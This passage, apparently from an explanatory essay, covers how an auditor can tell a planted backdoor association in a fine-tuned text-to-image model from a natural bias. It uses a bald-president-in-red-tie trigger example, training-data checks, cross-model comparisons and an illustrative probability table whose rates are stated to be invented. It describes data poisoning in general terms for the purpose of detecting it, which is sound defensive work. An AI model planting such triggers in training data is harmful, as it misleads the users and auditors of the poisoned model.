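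One of Li and colleagues' smaller experiments comes closer to a composite trigger. For "a photo of an assistant wearing a pink hat", the model drew a woman. They then removed the component that pointed towards "woman" from the vectors of selected words. Removing it from "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone made little difference, but removing it from the whole phrase "an assistant", or from "a pink hat", apparently made the model draw a man. So drawing a woman seems to have depended on both phrases, much as drawing the bald president depends on both trigger words. However, this rests on a few example images rather than measured rates.

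Li and colleagues also propose a bias adherence score, which estimates from the prompt's word vectors how unevenly the main word and its context contribute to a gender bias. For gender k, they compute

B(k) = Σ over i ≠ m of e(i, k) / Σ over all i of e(i, k), where e(i, k) = exp([cos(c_m, c_i) + cos(p_k, c_i)] / τ)

Here c_m is the vector for the main word, such as "assistant", and the c_i are the vectors for the selected words of the prompt. The vector p_k represents gender k, and τ controls how strongly the largest similarities dominate. The score is the larger of the two genders' values of |0.5 − B(k)|.

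They use the score to start a method for reducing bias, but it might also help an auditor predict which pairs interact naturally. If later training left the text encoder unchanged, planting an association would barely affect the score. A large measured contrast for a pair with a low score would then be harder to explain as natural. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the published score covers only gender.

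### Whether the training data support the association

An auditor with the training set can find the images whose captions contain both words and count how many show the attribute. Even a clean model can produce the attribute far more often than it appears in those images, as happened with the bald president in LAION-400M. It is better to compare the model's output with the training images for many harmless words or pairs too, and see whether the suspect pair is an outlier.

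An auditor can use the gender study by Girrbach and colleagues to estimate how extreme an outlier would have to be. Their straight-line fit explained about 64% of the variation between words, so its typical error is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 times the original spread. If the share of women varied between words with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the typical error would be 18 points, and only gaps of more than about twice that, or 36 points, would be unusual. All but one of the B² associations rose by more than 36 points, although an attribute like a top hat would need its own fit.

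This test is weak for rare word pairs. Only seven captions in LAION-400M contain both "professor" and "cinematic". None of the matching images showed a female professor, but with so few images, the true share could still be as high as 35%. "Einstein" and "writing" appear together in 88 captions, and none of the matching images showed a top hat, which limits the true share to about 3%.

Small details are also easy to miss. Girrbach and colleagues found that most people in LAION-400M take up less than 10% of the picture. The images are 256 by 256 pixels, so 10% is a box of about 81 by 81 pixels, and a tie inside it may be only a few pixels wide. The machine-written description of the person could easily omit the tie. In a manual check of 200 images, the software had missed at least one person in 7.5% of them.

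The training data can strongly support an association because someone planted it there. If the data contain hundreds of bald presidents in red ties, the auditor should therefore check how those images got there. It would be suspicious if most of them came from a handful of websites, entered the collection at about the same time, or had captions that described everything except the baldness and the tie. Images made by another image generator would also be suspicious, although many innocent training sets contain generated pictures.

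If the data contain almost no such images, the association came from somewhere else. The developer may have left part of the data out of the published set, perhaps for legal reasons, or someone may have changed the model after its main training. If the dataset is a collection of links, like LAION, the image at a link may also have changed since the developer downloaded it.

### Whether other models share it

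When unrelated models show the same association, the most likely cause is something they share, such as training images from the web. Cohen and colleagues found that their mined prompts also revealed fairly strong bias in other models. An auditor learns most by comparing the suspect model with two groups of models, one built on the same base model and one built on different base models.

If models from both groups draw the bald president, the association is probably a natural bias. If only models that share the suspect's base draw him, the association comes from the base model and could be natural or planted. If only the suspect draws him, the association probably entered during its own fine-tuning. The first inference can fail, because poisoned images on the open web could reach several developers' crawlers and plant the same association in unrelated models.

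The comparison models also show how much change is normal. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. Each model drew 100 random objects three times. They measured the same three quantities as *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, with some changes to how they processed the captions, and combined them into a single score:

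B_log = −[ln B_D + ln(1 − H_J) + ln(1 − M_G)]

B_D is the distribution score, H_J the Jaccard hallucination and M_G the generative miss rate. A higher B_log means more bias.

| Type of model | Mean B_log | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation (general-purpose) | −1.60 | 0.31 |
| Photo-realistic | −1.59 | 0.29 |
| Art | −1.16 | 0.79 |
| Animation and anime | −1.15 | 1.13 |

Models for art and anime are more biased on average, and their bias varies far more, because many of them draw particular characters or styles whatever the prompt. The most biased model failed to produce a recognisable version of the requested object in 79% of its images. This behaviour resembles a planted association without a trigger, but users of such models generally want the style.

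The differences between individual models are more useful to an auditor than these averages. Judging by their names, two of the uploads are both Stable Diffusion 1.5, and their scores differ by 0.06, which gives a rough idea of the measurement error. Versions 7 and 8 of DreamShaper, a popular fine-tuned model, differ by 0.60, ten times as much. Their distribution scores are 10.1 and 17.4, and nobody has suggested that anyone tampered with either version. In the 2023 study, deliberately biasing Stable Diffusion 1.5 lowered its distribution score by about eight points, and only on prompts with the triggers. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but ordinary fine-tuning can evidently move such a score about as far as a planted association does.

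The type labels are less reliable. Vice and colleagues list the original Stable Diffusion XL as a photo-realistic model, and several versions of Juggernaut XL, a fine-tuned version of it, as foundation models.

An auditor also can't learn much about a particular association from an overall score. The model ranked eleventh least biased of the 103 is called "dreambooth-nike", which suggests that someone fine-tuned it to draw Nike products. From three pictures each of 100 random objects, an auditor would learn little about how the model draws shoes, and even less about how it responds to one pair of words.

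An auditor would therefore need to measure the suspect pair in the comparison models, which Vice and colleagues didn't set out to do. Suppose the auditor does this with 20 harmless models that share the suspect model's base and purpose. If the suspect model were just another such model, it would have the highest rate of the 21 only about 5% of the time. Purpose matters because fine-tuning a model for portraits is more likely than fine-tuning it for landscapes to change how it draws presidents.

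### Adding up the evidence

Each test result counts against a different innocent explanation, so the tests work best together. Suppose an uploaded model based on Stable Diffusion XL behaves like the bald president model in the B² study. Its owner says it was fine-tuned on 5,000 landscape photographs.

Suppose a platform's scan has flagged this upload and 999 others because each has a strong association. Of these, 949 inherited the association from a base model, 50 acquired it by accident in fine-tuning, and one had it planted. The table shows how the evidence builds up by giving the number of each kind expected to remain after each test. The starting numbers and most of the rates at each step are invented.

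| Finding so far | Inherited | Accidental | Planted | Chance that the association is planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High attribute rate | 949 | 50 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Rate at least 20 points above the reference model's | 0 | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| No comparable model shares it | 0 | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| Contrast at least 30 points above the reference model's | 0 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 29% |
| Stated training data don't explain it | 0 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 78% |

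The president's rate is 52.6 points above the clean model's, so the upload passes the reference test, as all six B² associations would. An inherited association shouldn't pass. The next step assumes that half of the accidental associations also occur in similar models, for instance because many hobbyists train on the same popular dataset. If 20 other fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion XL rarely draw the bald president, the upload stays on the list.

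The difference between the contrasts is 41.8 points, above the threshold of 30. Three of the six B² associations exceed that threshold, and the table assumes that one in 20 accidental associations would. Finally, landscape photographs can't explain a president's tie. The table assumes that an honest owner's description would fail to explain the association one time in ten, and that the description given by someone who planted it would fail nine times in ten.

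An estimate of 78% would justify removing the upload from the platform while someone investigates, but not accusing its owner. The estimate depends heavily on the guesses behind it. It would fall to 47% if one in five accidental associations had such a large contrast. Researchers would have to compute contrasts for many word pairs in many harmless fine-tuned models to replace that guess with a measurement.

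The table also treats the tests as independent, which they are not. If the VLM mistakes orange ties for red ones and the suspect model draws more orange ties, the error will affect the reference test, the contrast and the comparison with other models. A person should look at a sample of the images before the tests' probabilities are multiplied together.

The contrast also discards half of the planted associations along with most of the accidental ones. A model that fails this contrast, as in the female professor example, still has about a 2% chance of containing a planted association.

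### Careless or deliberate

Now suppose the owner says the description was outdated and hands over the real training data, a press archive of one bald president, full of red ties and desks. The data explain the association, so the case for planting becomes much weaker.

If the model learned the association from an archive of one man, its images should also show his face, his office and perhaps the photographer's lighting, because nobody selected only the baldness and the tie. Prompts with "president" alone should also produce him often, since the archive contains no other presidents. If the suspect model draws many different bald men, and only when they are writing, the archive is a poor explanation. But someone who wanted to plant the association could have chosen that archive, and the resulting model would be identical.

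Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed a similar problem with image classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. But adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can also make a classifier trained on untouched data label it "tennis ball". By most definitions based on behaviour, the tennis ball is a backdoor too, although nobody planted it.

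Since behaviour alone can't separate the hat from the tennis ball, Khaddaj and colleagues rely on the assumption that NIST describes, that the planted feature is the strongest one in the data. They define the strength of a feature as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k training examples contain it. A strong feature is thus one where a single extra example changes the model a lot. To illustrate this, they trained 100,000 small classifiers on random halves of a poisoned dataset.

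An auditor with the training data could retrain the model without the suspicious pictures and see whether the association disappears. This would show whether those pictures caused it, but not why they were in the dataset. Generating more images wouldn't answer that either. The auditor would need evidence of what people did, such as records of who added the files and when, their messages to each other, or a script in the training folder that counts examples of the association, such as bald men in red ties.
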